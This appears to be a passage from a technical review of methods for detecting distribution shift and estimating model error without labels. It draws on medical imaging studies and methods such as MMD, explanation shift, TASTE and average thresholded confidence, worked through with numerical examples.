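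Some shifts were also far easier to detect than others. About 150 images from each of the two datasets being compared were enough to detect a shift to photographs too poor for a doctor to interpret. The domain classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect a switch to all-female patients 79% of the time, and the other tests failed. Missing that switch would have done little harm, though, because the retinopathy model detected 66% of the cases that needed referral in both women and men.

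A switch to patients with other eye diseases was easy to detect, but whether it did harm depends on the metric. The model's accuracy fell from 94% to 90%, while the share of referable cases it identified rose from 66% to 82%.

Results on aerial photographs are similarly mixed. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, ran eight drift tests from two open-source libraries on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger windows generally improved detection, but the size of the improvement depended on the test, the dataset and the network that supplied the representation. A drone operator also has to wait for the window to fill before running the test.

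### COVID-19 in the chest X-rays

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough hospital study of input tests. It covers the arrival of a new disease, using 239,235 chest radiographs taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system near Toronto. The model predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and its labels were extracted from the radiologists' reports by software.

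Kore and colleagues turned each image into 512 numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them, and added the model's own 14 outputs. They used MMD to compare 500 recent images with 500 from an earlier period, and moved both windows forward in time. This combined test detected, after a delay, both the arrival of COVID-19 in spring 2020 and the end of the first wave. Meanwhile, the model's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed.

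The test may have responded to more than the disease itself. Fewer people came to hospital for other reasons during the first wave, which also changed the mix of patients. The researchers did not correct for repeated testing, so an isolated alarm would be weak evidence of a shift.

They then created shifts artificially by replacing part of the new batch with images from one group of patients. With 4,000 images on each side, the combined test detected the change when 5% of the batch was replaced with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30% for patients over 65. Part of the difference comes from the groups' starting shares. Young patients made up 6% of the total, so replacing 5% of the batch nearly doubled their share, whereas the same replacement with older patients would only have raised theirs from 62% to about 64%. Starting shares can't be the whole explanation, because the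 test was better at detecting extra inpatients, the largest class of patient, than extra outpatients.

Sample size mattered at least as much. When the researchers replaced part of the batch with images of men, a test with 4,000 images in each sample gave a p-value below 0.05 once the replaced share reached 40%. With 500 images in each sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even at 50%. A large radiology department may take 4,000 chest X-rays within days, but a small one could need months, and the warning may come too late to be useful.

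Averages also hid changes in the model's performance on individual diseases. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the scores averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%. These included F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags. The F1 scores for individual diseases changed more, but tracking 14 separate scores is hard work, and the researchers found them very noisy.

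They conclude from this that performance is a poor proxy for drift. In one sense that must be true, because a benign shift by definition leaves performance unchanged. Whether the pandemic harmed this model is a separate question. It does not seem to have lowered average performance across the 14 findings, but COVID-19 was not one of them, so a score based on them could not show how the model handled the new disease. The input test did at least show that the patients had changed.

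A clinical tool in Amsterdam also performed consistently through a pandemic year. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a model that predicts from vital signs and laboratory results whether a blood culture will find bacteria. It ran silently in the emergency department from October 2021 to September 2022 and covered 3,035 visits, 328 of which involved COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. Hospital admissions also fell by more than normal variation would explain. The AUC still averaged 0.78, in line with the 0.75 to 0.81 of the original validations, and no month fell outside the control limits, the range expected from ordinary monthly variation.

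Those limits were wide because there were only about 34 positive cultures a month, which gives each monthly AUC a standard error of around 0.05. The monthly values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, and a moderate drop lasting a month or two could have gone unnoticed. It is also unclear whether an input test would have raised an alarm, because the medians of most of the model's inputs were close to those in the training data. Median heart rate, for example, went from 94 to 92. The patients' diagnoses and the hospital's rules had changed much more than the model's inputs.

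AUC can also stay steady through a change that matters to the people using the model. In *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) tested software for diagnosing COVID-19 in 12 hospitals in Minnesota. The share of patients with the disease fell from 20.4% in the first week to 4.8% in the early months of 2021, while the AUC stayed at 0.70. AUC does not depend on how common a disease is, but the probability that a flagged patient has the disease does. If the software flagged 60% of patients with COVID-19 and 30% of those without, 34% of flagged patients would have had the disease in the first week, but only 9% in the later period.

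### Why watch the inputs at all

The best reason to monitor inputs is that labels come late. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider. Clalit uses a model with 48 features to predict which chronically ill patients will be admitted to hospital within a year, so that nurses can contact them first. Full outcomes take a year to arrive. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new test kit for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood. By the middle of the year, Clalit's input monitor had flagged the change in that feature, and an investigation traced it to the kit.

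The effect on the model was small. When the team reran it with and without a correction for the new kit, the risk scores of nearly 10% of patients were off by more than 0.1 percentage points after 18 months, and those of about 1% were off by more than a full point. Noori and colleagues consider such errors potentially meaningful in the clinic, and they note that the same drift in a more important feature could have had a larger effect. But they do not report whether the model became less accurate or whether the nurses would have contacted different patients. The monitor detected a real change with a known cause months before anyone could have detected a problem from outcomes, though the change probably did little harm.

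Labels can also be misleading when they do arrive. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its model on a fixed sample of 90 men and 10 women each month. Suppose the model is wrong on 8% of men and 20% of women. The monthly check gives an error rate of 9.2%, which is correct as long as 90% of the patients are men. If the patient population shifts to 90% women, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the check still gives 9.2%. An input test would show the hospital that its sample no longer matched its patients.

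Automatic labelling has a similar weakness. Software that extracts diagnoses from doctors' notes may become less accurate if the notes change. Kore and colleagues cite research that found more negative language in notes about obese patients, so an increase in such patients could distort the labels and hide a drop in performance. The labels may also omit a new disease, as with COVID-19.

An input alarm is still not evidence of harm. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, says that data shifts are a leading contributor to drops in performance, though not every shift causes one. That may well be right, but an operator can't tell from it how likely a particular alarm is to be serious. That likelihood depends on how often benign shifts occur, which few hospitals have published.

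Input shifts of similar size can have opposite effects on a model's performance. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that looks for tumours in microscope images of tissue. The reference images came from three hospitals that used the same scanner, and two other hospitals each used a different one. Measured by MMD, the images from each of these two hospitals were about 25 times as far from the reference set as ordinary batches of reference images were. The model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other.

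Another measure, the Mahalanobis distance, did separate the two hospitals, but it was higher at the one where the model did slightly better. It was about 270 times the normal level there and about 130 times at the hospital where the model failed. Guan and Zhou tested 20 batches from each hospital, but the batches all came from the same two collections of images, so this amounts to two cases. That is enough to show that a large shift need not be harmful, but not to estimate how often large shifts are harmful.

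When Almansour and Tonguz moved three classifiers to the same new collection of aerial photographs, accuracy fell by 13.8 percentage points for the smallest and by 7.4 for a vision transformer, a different kind of network. No density-based test could show this difference, because the new images were the same for all three classifiers.

Researchers who favour input tests mostly accept this. Koch and colleagues call it an important limitation of their own work. They explain that under the European rules for medical devices, an alarm would lead the manufacturer to look for the cause, reassess the risks and change the product only if necessary. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) similarly describes hospitals investigating first, then deciding whether anything needs correcting. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI, recommends combining input statistics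 with regular revalidation on newly collected patients.

An input test used this way can reduce labelling considerably. A clinic that labelled 900 cases every month, enough for a standard error of one percentage point at an error rate near 10%, would label 10,800 a year. If it instead labelled 900 cases only after an alarm from a weekly input test at the 0.05 level, it would label about 2,300 a year because of false alarms, plus 900 for each real shift. It would label more than on the monthly schedule if real shifts, harmful or benign, set off more than about nine alarms a year. That is quite possible when the test uses large batches and the population changes with the seasons. Shift C would never set off an alarm, so the clinic would still need to label some cases on a regular schedule.

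## Measuring the shift where the model is sensitive

An input test does not depend on which features the model uses. The simplest way to account for the model is to run the same kind of test on its outputs.

### Testing the model's outputs

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this black box shift detection, because the operator needs the model's outputs but no knowledge of its internals. In their example, a pneumonia model flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in one week of January. Because the model is fixed, the X-rays it receives must have changed.

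For label shift, they prove the stronger result that the outputs keep the same distribution if and only if the labels do. The proof assumes that every label in the deployment data also occurs in the reference data. It also assumes that the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each output for each true label, is invertible. A model that flagged 10% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones would fail this condition, because it would flag 10% of patients however common the disease became. On handwritten digits, the method detected label shift almost as reliably as a test on the true labels, which an operator would not have.

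Tests on a model's outputs also work well on other kinds of shift. In the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, the classifier's output was the best representation for detecting shift. With 100 deployment images, KS tests on its ten class probabilities detected 47% of the simulated shifts, while a test on the predicted classes alone detected 22%. If the model's probability for "cat" drops from 99% to 60%, the predicted class stays the same, so only the tests on the probabilities can detect the drop.

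The advantage was larger for adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to mislead the classifier. With 1,000 images, the output test detected 83% of these shifts, while an MMD test on compressed images detected 40%. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of the gap, but a gap in this direction would be expected because the attack greatly changes the outputs while barely changing the pixels.

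These tests can be slow, because each new batch has to be compared with the whole reference set. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* describes a method that uses the reference data only once, to set thresholds on the model's confidence and calculate what share of inputs should exceed each one. The method then only counts how many recent inputs exceed each threshold. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it took about five orders of magnitude less computing time than the best existing method and detected shifts at least as well.

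On the three shifts from the earlier example, a test on a reported score of x1 would detect shift B and ignore the harmless shift A. None of the four input tests did this, but the output test would still miss shift C. Outputs can also change without a rise in errors. In the invented clinic, the label shift and the covariate shift change the outputs equally, but only the covariate shift raises the error rate. An output test also can't distinguish a real drop in listening from the faulty join at the streaming service that Leest and colleagues describe.

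Nguyen and colleagues found benign output shifts in real data. On four datasets (diabetes readmissions, bank marketing, credit defaults and US census records), their model's accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points, their threshold for harm. Five detectors still separated the shifted data from the reference data with an AUC of at least 0.9, and two of the five use only the model's outputs. The threshold is based on a sample size of 1,280 rather than the consequences of lost accuracy, so some operators would consider a four-point drop harmful. Even so, the detectors did not indicate that the drop was small.

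### Testing what each feature contributes

A model's output combines the effects of all the features, so changes in two features can cancel out. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests each feature's contribution separately, using Shapley values from game theory. If the features of an input are revealed one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The Shapley values for an input add up to the difference between its output and the average output.

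Suppose a model computes x1 + x2. In the reference data, x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x2 between 1 and 2. In deployment, the two ranges are swapped. The outputs have the same distribution as before, so a test on the outputs doesn't detect the change. The contribution of x1, which is x1 minus its reference average of 0.5, used to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and now lies between 0.5 and 1.5. It has shifted up by 1, and the contribution of x2 has shifted down by 1.

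To detect such a change, Mougan and colleagues train a domain classifier on the contributions instead of the inputs. If its AUC on fresh examples is clearly above 0.5, they report an explanation shift and use the classifier to find which features are responsible.

In an earlier version of the paper, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) simulated a rise in the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.2, while each feature kept its own distribution. The label depended on the product of the two features. With 50,000 examples on each side, KS tests on the features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while the same test on the contributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. When they shifted a third feature that had no effect on the label, the input test detected the shift, but the outputs and contributions stayed the same.

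That second result depends on how the software computes the contributions. One common definition uses correlations in the reference data to fill in unknown features from the known ones. Suppose the model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but the two have a correlation of 0.8, with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1. Learning x2 changes the expected output, so x2 contributes 0.4 × x2. If a broken sensor adds 5 to x2, its contribution rises by 2, and the detector reports an explanation shift even though the model's outputs haven't changed. An operator who wants to ignore unused features needs a definition that varies each feature independently of the others.

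The extra sensitivity can also pick up shifts that do no harm. In the swapped-ranges example, the model makes no errors if the right answer is still x1 + x2. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from other places. The explanation shift was largest for Puerto Rico, and citizenship status was the feature most responsible. These results give an engineer a place to start investigating, but they don't show how many more commutes the model got wrong. Mougan and colleagues state that their method can't detect concept shift or predict a loss of performance.

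### How TASTE combines density and sensitivity

Kozyra and Reinert use the density of the inputs as well as the model. Their method, TASTE (short for task-aware Stein operators), measures how far the inputs have moved in the directions that affect the output. It needs three quantities at each input x:

- **The score of the reference density**, ∇log p(x). This is a vector that points towards more probable inputs and is longer where the density changes faster. For a standard normal distribution it is simply −x. It has nothing to do with the scores that a classifier gives its inputs.
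- **The gradient of the model**, ∇f(x), which is how fast the output changes as each feature increases.
- **The Laplacian of the model**, Δf(x), which is the sum of the second derivatives and measures how the output curves.

The Langevin Stein operator puts them together:

L_p f(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

The operator applied to f has an average of zero over the reference distribution. With a single feature, multiplying it by the density p gives p f″ + p′ f′, which is the derivative of p f′. The average is the integral of that derivative along the whole line, which equals the difference between the values of p f′ at the two ends. The density vanishes at both ends, so the average is zero unless f grows extremely fast.

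For example, if f(x) = x² and the reference distribution is a standard normal, the operator equals 2 − 2x². The average of x² is 1, so the average of the operator is 0. If the standard deviation halves, the average of x² falls to 0.25 and the average of the operator rises to 1.5.

TASTE's measure of shift is the average over the deployment inputs, S_f = E_q[L_p f(X)]. The same argument applies to the deployment density q, so the average of Δf + ∇log q · ∇f over deployment inputs is also zero. Subtracting this from S_f removes the Laplacian and leaves

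S_f = −E_q[∇f(X) · ∇log(q(X)/p(X))]

The second vector, ∇log(q/p), points toward inputs that have become relatively more common. If the model's output does not change in that direction, the product is zero, however far the inputs have moved. Calculating S_f requires only averaging L_p f over a batch of deployment inputs, without estimating q.

### A shift of ten units in two directions

In Kozyra and Reinert's simplest experiment, the two features x1 and x2 are independent standard normals and the right answer is x2 − x1. They move the mean of the inputs by 10 units, in a different direction each time. The KL divergence is 10²/2 = 50 nats for every direction.

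For a model that computes x2 − x1 exactly, the gradient is (−1, 1) everywhere, and ∇log(q/p) equals the shift. A shift along (1, 1) adds 7.07 to both features, so S_f = −(−7.07 + 7.07) = 0. A shift along (1, −1) adds 7.07 to x1 and subtracts 7.07 from x2, so S_f = −(−7.07 − 7.07) = 14.1.

The exact model makes no error in either case. Its output correctly reflects an average fall of 14.1 in x2 − x1. An operator who treated a large S_f as a sign of harm would take an error-free model out of service.

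Kozyra and Reinert used a small neural network instead, and its error did rise and fall with S_f, with its peak along (1, −1). The network had learned only from inputs near the origin and had to extrapolate to inputs ten standard deviations away. A simple case shows why error and sensitivity go together here. Suppose a model has learned the right formula with slopes 5% too small, so that it computes 0.95 × (x2 − x1):

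| | KL divergence | S_f, exact model | Mean squared error, exact model | Mean squared error, slopes 5% too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Shift along (1, 1) | 50 nats | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Shift along (1, −1) | 50 nats | 14.1 | 0 | 0.505 |

The slope error has little effect until the inputs move in the direction of the slope. TASTE is therefore most useful when the operator has reason to doubt that the model extrapolates well, as is probably the case with most neural networks.

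The example gives less support for using TASTE in place of output tests. With a linear model and a standard normal reference, S_f is the change in the average output with the sign reversed, so a test on the outputs would have detected the same shift without a density model. S_f and the change in average output can differ with a curved model or another reference density, but the difference doesn't always favour TASTE.

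S_f can miss a harmful shift such as shift B, the narrowing of x1. Suppose the model reports the probability of a positive label as 1/(1 + e^(−x1)). The values of L_p f on the two sides of the decision boundary then have opposite signs and cancel exactly, so S_f stays at zero. A KS test on the reported probabilities would easily detect the shift.

For classifiers, Kozyra and Reinert use the probability of whichever class the model predicts, which prevents the cancellation. The average is then about −0.20 on the reference data and −0.13 under shift B. The reference average is no longer zero because the probability of the predicted class has a kink at the decision boundary, but the operator can measure this average and subtract it.

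The choice of operator also matters. Kozyra and Reinert also examined a simpler operator that uses the output and its first derivatives. In the two-dimensional example, one natural version of this operator gives zero along (1, −1), the direction in which the output changes fastest.

### When the density model is wrong

In practice nobody knows p, so the operator has to learn its score from data. For images, Kozyra and Reinert mostly take it from a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. Because the learned score is imperfect, the average over the reference data is not exactly zero, so they compute that average on held-out reference inputs and subtract it. If nothing has shifted, the corrected average is zero apart from sampling noise, however poor the density model is.

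Once the inputs do shift, the correction no longer removes the whole error. If ŝ is the learned score, what remains is

E_p[(ŝ(X) − ∇log p(X)) · ∇f(X) × (q(X)/p(X) − 1)]

Suppose the model outputs x1 and ignores x2, and the two features are independent standard normals. The density model has wrongly learned a slight correlation between them, so the first component of its score is −x1 + 0.2 × x2 instead of −x1. The average over the reference data is still zero, so subtracting it does not remove the error. Then a broken sensor adds 5 to x2. TASTE's average becomes 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as if x1 had fallen by 1, and the operator gets an alarm about a feature that the model does not use.

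Kozyra and Reinert bound this error by a product of three terms, which measure the quality of the score, the size of the gradient and the size of the shift. They acknowledge that they have no simple practical test of whether a given density model is good enough. This is a serious gap because the bound is loosest for large shifts, where a density-based test raises the most benign alarms.

### Digits and photographs

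The most direct evidence for TASTE comes from handwritten digits. Kozyra and Reinert added blank borders to the MNIST images, so that they could move a digit without cutting part of it off, and trained a convolutional network on them. They then moved the test digits by increasing distances, or rotated them by up to 90 degrees. Moving the digits barely changed the accuracy or TASTE's average, but rotating them lowered the accuracy, and TASTE's average rose as the accuracy fell. Scores based on the density alone did not distinguish the moved digits from the rotated ones.

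This is what a task-relevant detector should do, but the test is small. The researchers chose the two changes because convolutional networks were already known to tolerate one and not the other, whereas an operator faces changes whose effect on the model is unknown.

They also tested how well TASTE detects single altered images on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They compared it with nine other methods on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, most of which use the model's confidence or distances between its internal features. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen altered or foreign image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5.

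| | TASTE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial images | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, noise, blur, fog and similar | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation, scaling and similar | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, images from other datasets | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, overall | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet, adversarial images | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, images from other datasets | 0.85 | 0.94 |
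| ImageNet, overall | 0.80 | 0.76 |

TASTE has the best overall score on both collections, although other methods beat it in five of the six categories. No other method does well in every category. On ImageNet, the method that scores best on images from other datasets scores only 0.38 on adversarial images, and the one that scores best on adversarial images scores 0.48 on images from other datasets.

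The overall figure also depends on the mix of test sets. On ImageNet, ten of the fifteen sets are adversarial, which favours TASTE over its closest rival. If the adversarial and non-adversarial categories had equal weight, TASTE's lead would shrink from about 0.04 to about 0.01.

The ImageNet figures are for an extended version. The ordinary version tracks only the probability of the predicted class and may miss changes in the other 999 classes. The extended version calculates a response for every class and adds up the 50 largest and the 50 smallest, which raised the overall AUC from 0.72 to 0.80. Both versions leave out the Laplacian, which takes too much computation to estimate well at that scale.

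It is hard to tell from these results how well TASTE detects harm, because the benchmarks count flagging any altered image as a success, whether or not the classifier gets the image wrong. A perfect task-relevant detector would score lower for ignoring altered images that the classifier still handles correctly.

The adversarial images are more informative, because attackers design them to cause errors. With one standard attack on CIFAR-10, TASTE's AUC was 0.43, worse than guessing, when the attack could change each colour value by up to 2 steps out of 255, and 0.76 when the limit was 8 steps. The AUC of a simple confidence score fell from 0.58 to 0.13, because a strong attack makes the classifier give wrong answers with high confidence. TASTE could therefore complement a confidence score, but it doesn't reliably respond to small changes that cause errors.

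Kozyra and Reinert also removed parts of the operator to see which mattered. Without the Laplacian, the overall AUC on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 0.630 to 0.625. Using only the size of the density score lowered it to 0.578, which supports combining the score with information about the model. However, on noise, blur and fog, the density score alone did slightly better than TASTE, at 0.64 against 0.62. On the digits, better estimates of the Laplacian improved the results, so it isn't safe to drop it everywhere.

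Running the method is slow but feasible. On ImageNet it takes about 120 milliseconds per image on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 6 for a simple confidence score. Using a low-resolution diffusion model made it about four times as fast, but lowered the AUC on images from other datasets from 0.74 to 0.69. (These figures come from a separate ImageNet experiment that used the model's raw output for the predicted class.)

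TASTE needs extra computing, but it can also help an operator find the cause of an alarm. L_p f is a sum with one term per feature, so TASTE can show which features, or which pixels, produced the signal. Kozyra and Reinert tested this on photographs of manufactured products with defects, using a classifier and a density model, neither trained on such products. The pixel-level AUC was 0.87 for textures such as leather or wood, but 0.61 for objects, where a defect may be a missing part. This localization is too weak for factory inspection, but it may be enough to point an engineer to a smudge on a lens.

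### A feature that the model should have used

Every method so far in this section disregards features that the model ignores. This prevents many alarms about harmless shifts, but it assumes that the model was right to ignore those features.

Suppose a model outputs x1, and the right answer is also x1 unless x2 is above 3, in which case it is x1 + x2. In the reference data both features are standard normals, so x2 exceeds 3 only about once in 740 inputs. The model's mean squared error is 0.015, low enough that few engineers would suspect a problem. In deployment, the mean of x2 moves from 0 to 5. Now x2 is above 3 for 98% of inputs, and the mean squared error rises to 25.8.

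| | Reference | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean output | 0 | 0 |
| S_f | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 12.5 nats |
| Mean squared error | 0.015 | 25.8 |

The model uses only x1, and the distribution of x1 hasn't changed, so the outputs keep exactly the same distribution. S_f stays at zero because the gradient is (1, 0) and the shift is along x2. There is no explanation shift either, because x2 contributes zero before and after the shift. The relation between inputs and labels is also unchanged, so this is an ordinary covariate shift, and any of the usual input tests on x2 would detect it in a small batch.

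Rabanser and colleagues recognized that a shift could leave a model's outputs unchanged, but speculated that this would be exceedingly unlikely unless someone arranged it. That may be true of photographs, where most changes affect many pixels at once, but it is less safe to assume for tabular data. For example, a model might learn to set a drug's dose from body weight alone because nearly all the patients in the reference data had healthy kidneys. If a kidney clinic then adopts the model and its patients have similar weights, the recommended doses will look normal, but many will be too high.

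This is the best argument for keeping an input test alongside the model-based ones, but the input test can't show that the shift is harmful. If the right answer had been x1 everywhere, the same shift in x2 would have been harmless, yet the inputs, outputs and gradients would have been identical. Only labels can distinguish the two cases. The operator may already have a few useful ones. Among 10,000 labelled reference examples, about 13 have x2 above 3, and the model is wrong by more than 3 on all of them.

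## Estimating the error without labels

Several methods estimate a model's error rate in deployment from labelled reference data and unlabelled deployment inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no such method can work for every shift. Under their Proposition 1, an operator who knows the reference distribution and the distribution of deployment inputs perfectly can still work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X) in deployment.

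For one direction of the proof, if the operator knows P(Y|X), they can calculate the error rate by averaging the model's expected loss over the deployment inputs. For the other direction, suppose two possible versions of P(Y|X) differ on some inputs. A model could predict, for each of those inputs, a label that is less likely under the first version than under the second. It would make more errors under the first version, but its inputs and outputs would be the same under both, so the operator couldn't tell from unlabelled data which error rate is right.

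For example, suppose the input x is either 0 or 1 and the model outputs x. Half of the reference labels are 1. The input is 1 for 90% of the examples labelled 1 and for 20% of those labelled 0, so the error rate is 15%. In deployment, the share of inputs equal to 1 rises from 55% to 76%.

- **Under label shift**, the share π of examples labelled 1 must satisfy 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.76, so π = 0.8. The error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.
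- **Under covariate shift**, the model is still wrong on 18.2% of the inputs equal to 1 and 11.1% of those equal to 0. The error rate is 0.76 × 18.2% + 0.24 × 11.1% = 16.5%.

With a tolerance of one percentage point, the same unlabelled data indicate either an improvement or a harmful shift. Without any assumption, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, because every deployment label might equal x, or none might.

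Collecting more inputs would only confirm the 76%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models that return several plausible labels. Even unlimited unlabelled inputs can't reveal how the labels are distributed among them, but an assumption such as covariate shift rules out some of the possibilities.

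The proposition covers arbitrary classifiers, so a particular model can be an exception. If this model had been wrong on 10% of the examples with each label, both assumptions would have given an error rate of 10%.

Knowing whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs can help an operator choose an estimate. Lipton and colleagues associate label shift with predicting causes from effects, as in diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. They associate covariate shift with predicting effects from causes. If x is a symptom and nothing else has changed, 12% is the more natural estimate, but a new scanner would undermine that estimate.

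The inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption. If 95% of them were 1, label shift alone could not explain the change, because no mix of the two classes gives more than 90%. Images allow many more such checks than a single binary input does. Roschewitz and colleagues use both the model's outputs and the features from a self-supervised network to distinguish prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two. Their method worked on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, but Garg and colleagues' result still applies, because a covariate shift could in principle produce exactly the same inputs as a prevalence shift.

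### Importance weighting

Importance weighting estimates the deployment risk by giving more weight to the labelled reference examples that resemble the deployment inputs. Under covariate shift,

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(X) × loss(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

In the example, the model is wrong on 15 of every 100 reference examples, 10 with x = 1 and 5 with x = 0. The weights are 0.76/0.55 = 1.38 for x = 1 and 0.24/0.45 = 0.53 for x = 0, so the weighted number of errors is 10 × 1.38 + 5 × 0.53 = 16.5. Under label shift, the operator instead weights the 5 errors with label 1 by 1.6 and the 10 errors with label 0 by 0.4, and gets 5 × 1.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 12.

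The covariate-shift weights depend only on the inputs, so a domain classifier can estimate them. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a probability c of coming from deployment, that input's weight is c/(1 − c). Importance weighting thus uses the same comparison as a density-based test, but uses it to weight the model's errors.

Reweighting can't estimate the error on inputs that never occur in the reference data, because there are no labelled examples to reweight. If 10% of the deployment inputs are of a new kind, the model could be wrong on anywhere from none to all of them, so the overall error rate is uncertain by 10 percentage points, however much reference data the operator has. Software that rescales the weights to average one hides this uncertainty by treating the error rate on the new inputs as equal to the error rate on the rest.

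Importance weighting can badly underestimate the error well before the overlap disappears. In the earlier example, the model ignores x2, although x2 affects the right answer once it is above 3. When the mean of x2 rose to 5, the mean squared error went from 0.015 to 25.8. The importance-weighted estimate also rises, because the few reference examples with x2 above 3 get far more weight. But the largest x2 among 10,000 reference examples is typically about 3.8, and 88% of the deployment inputs lie beyond that. Even with the exact densities, a typical estimate is only about 2, or about 11 with rescaled weights. Both are far too low, but they are more than a hundred times the reference error, so the operator would rightly be alarmed.

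The same sensitivity can make the estimate unreliable when the shifted feature doesn't matter. Under shift A, which moves only the unused x2, a single example in a typical sample of 10,000 has more than 40% of the total weight. If the model is wrong on that example, the estimated error rate rises above 40%. Under shift B, which narrows the spread of x1, no weight exceeds 2, and the estimate is close to the true error rate of 13.7%.

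### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), avoids densities and uses only the model's confidence:

1. Score each labelled reference example by the model's confidence, such as its highest class probability.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of reference examples scoring below it equals the model's error rate on them.
3. Score the deployment inputs in the same way. The share below the threshold is the estimated error rate.

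Suppose a model is wrong on two of ten reference examples, and its confidence on the ten is 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.53. A threshold of 0.60 leaves two scores below it, matching the number of errors. On ten deployment inputs, the model's confidence is 0.98, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.77, 0.71, 0.64, 0.59, 0.56 and 0.52. Three of these are below 0.60, so the estimated error rate is 30%. A simpler method, average confidence, takes the mean of the ten deployment scores as the estimated accuracy. That gives 74.4%, or an error rate of 25.6%.

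The two reference examples below the threshold may differ from the two that the model got wrong. ATC relies on there being as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it. The choice of threshold makes these two numbers equal in the reference data, and the estimate is correct if they are also equal in deployment.

The table compares the two methods on the three shifts from the earlier example, assuming that the model's confidence rises as x1 moves away from zero.

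| | True error rate | Importance weighting | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift A | 7.7% | Very noisy | 7.7% |
| Shift B | 13.7% | 13.7% | 15.2% |
| Shift C | 15.3% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

ATC handles the harmless shift A better, because x2 doesn't affect the model's confidence. For the same reason, it would miss the harm from a shift in x2 if the right answer depended on x2 but the model ignored it. Both methods miss shift C, where only the labels change.

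In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested ATC on many image and text datasets. On new collections of ImageNet photographs, its accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. Average confidence was off by 6.0 points, importance weighting based on the model's confidence by 6.5, and a method based on disagreement between two models by 6.2. ATC did much worse when familiar classes contained new subgroups, such as dog breeds absent from the reference data. On a dataset with 17 classes of living things, its average error was 4.2 points with familiar subgroups and 11.4 with new ones, though the other methods did even worse.

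Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, give a likely reason. A classifier's probabilities reflect uncertainty where classes overlap, but they are a poor guide to errors on kinds of input the model has never seen.

A model's confidence can also barely change while its error rate rises sharply. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) follows a model trained on Telegram data from January. By May, its error rate had risen from 13% to 35%, but the average of one minus its confidence had risen only from 21% to 24%. An operator who relied on that average would not have acted, because the 3-point rise was within their tolerance of 5 points.

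A single threshold also works poorly when some classes are rare, because a model trained mostly on common classes tends to be overconfident when it predicts those and underconfident when it predicts rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore set a separate threshold for each predicted class. They tested this on 197 shifts, of which seven were collections of skin-lesion images from other institutions and the rest were artificial corruptions of small photographs. Separate thresholds cut ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and to 2.9 when the researchers first recalibrated the model's probabilities.

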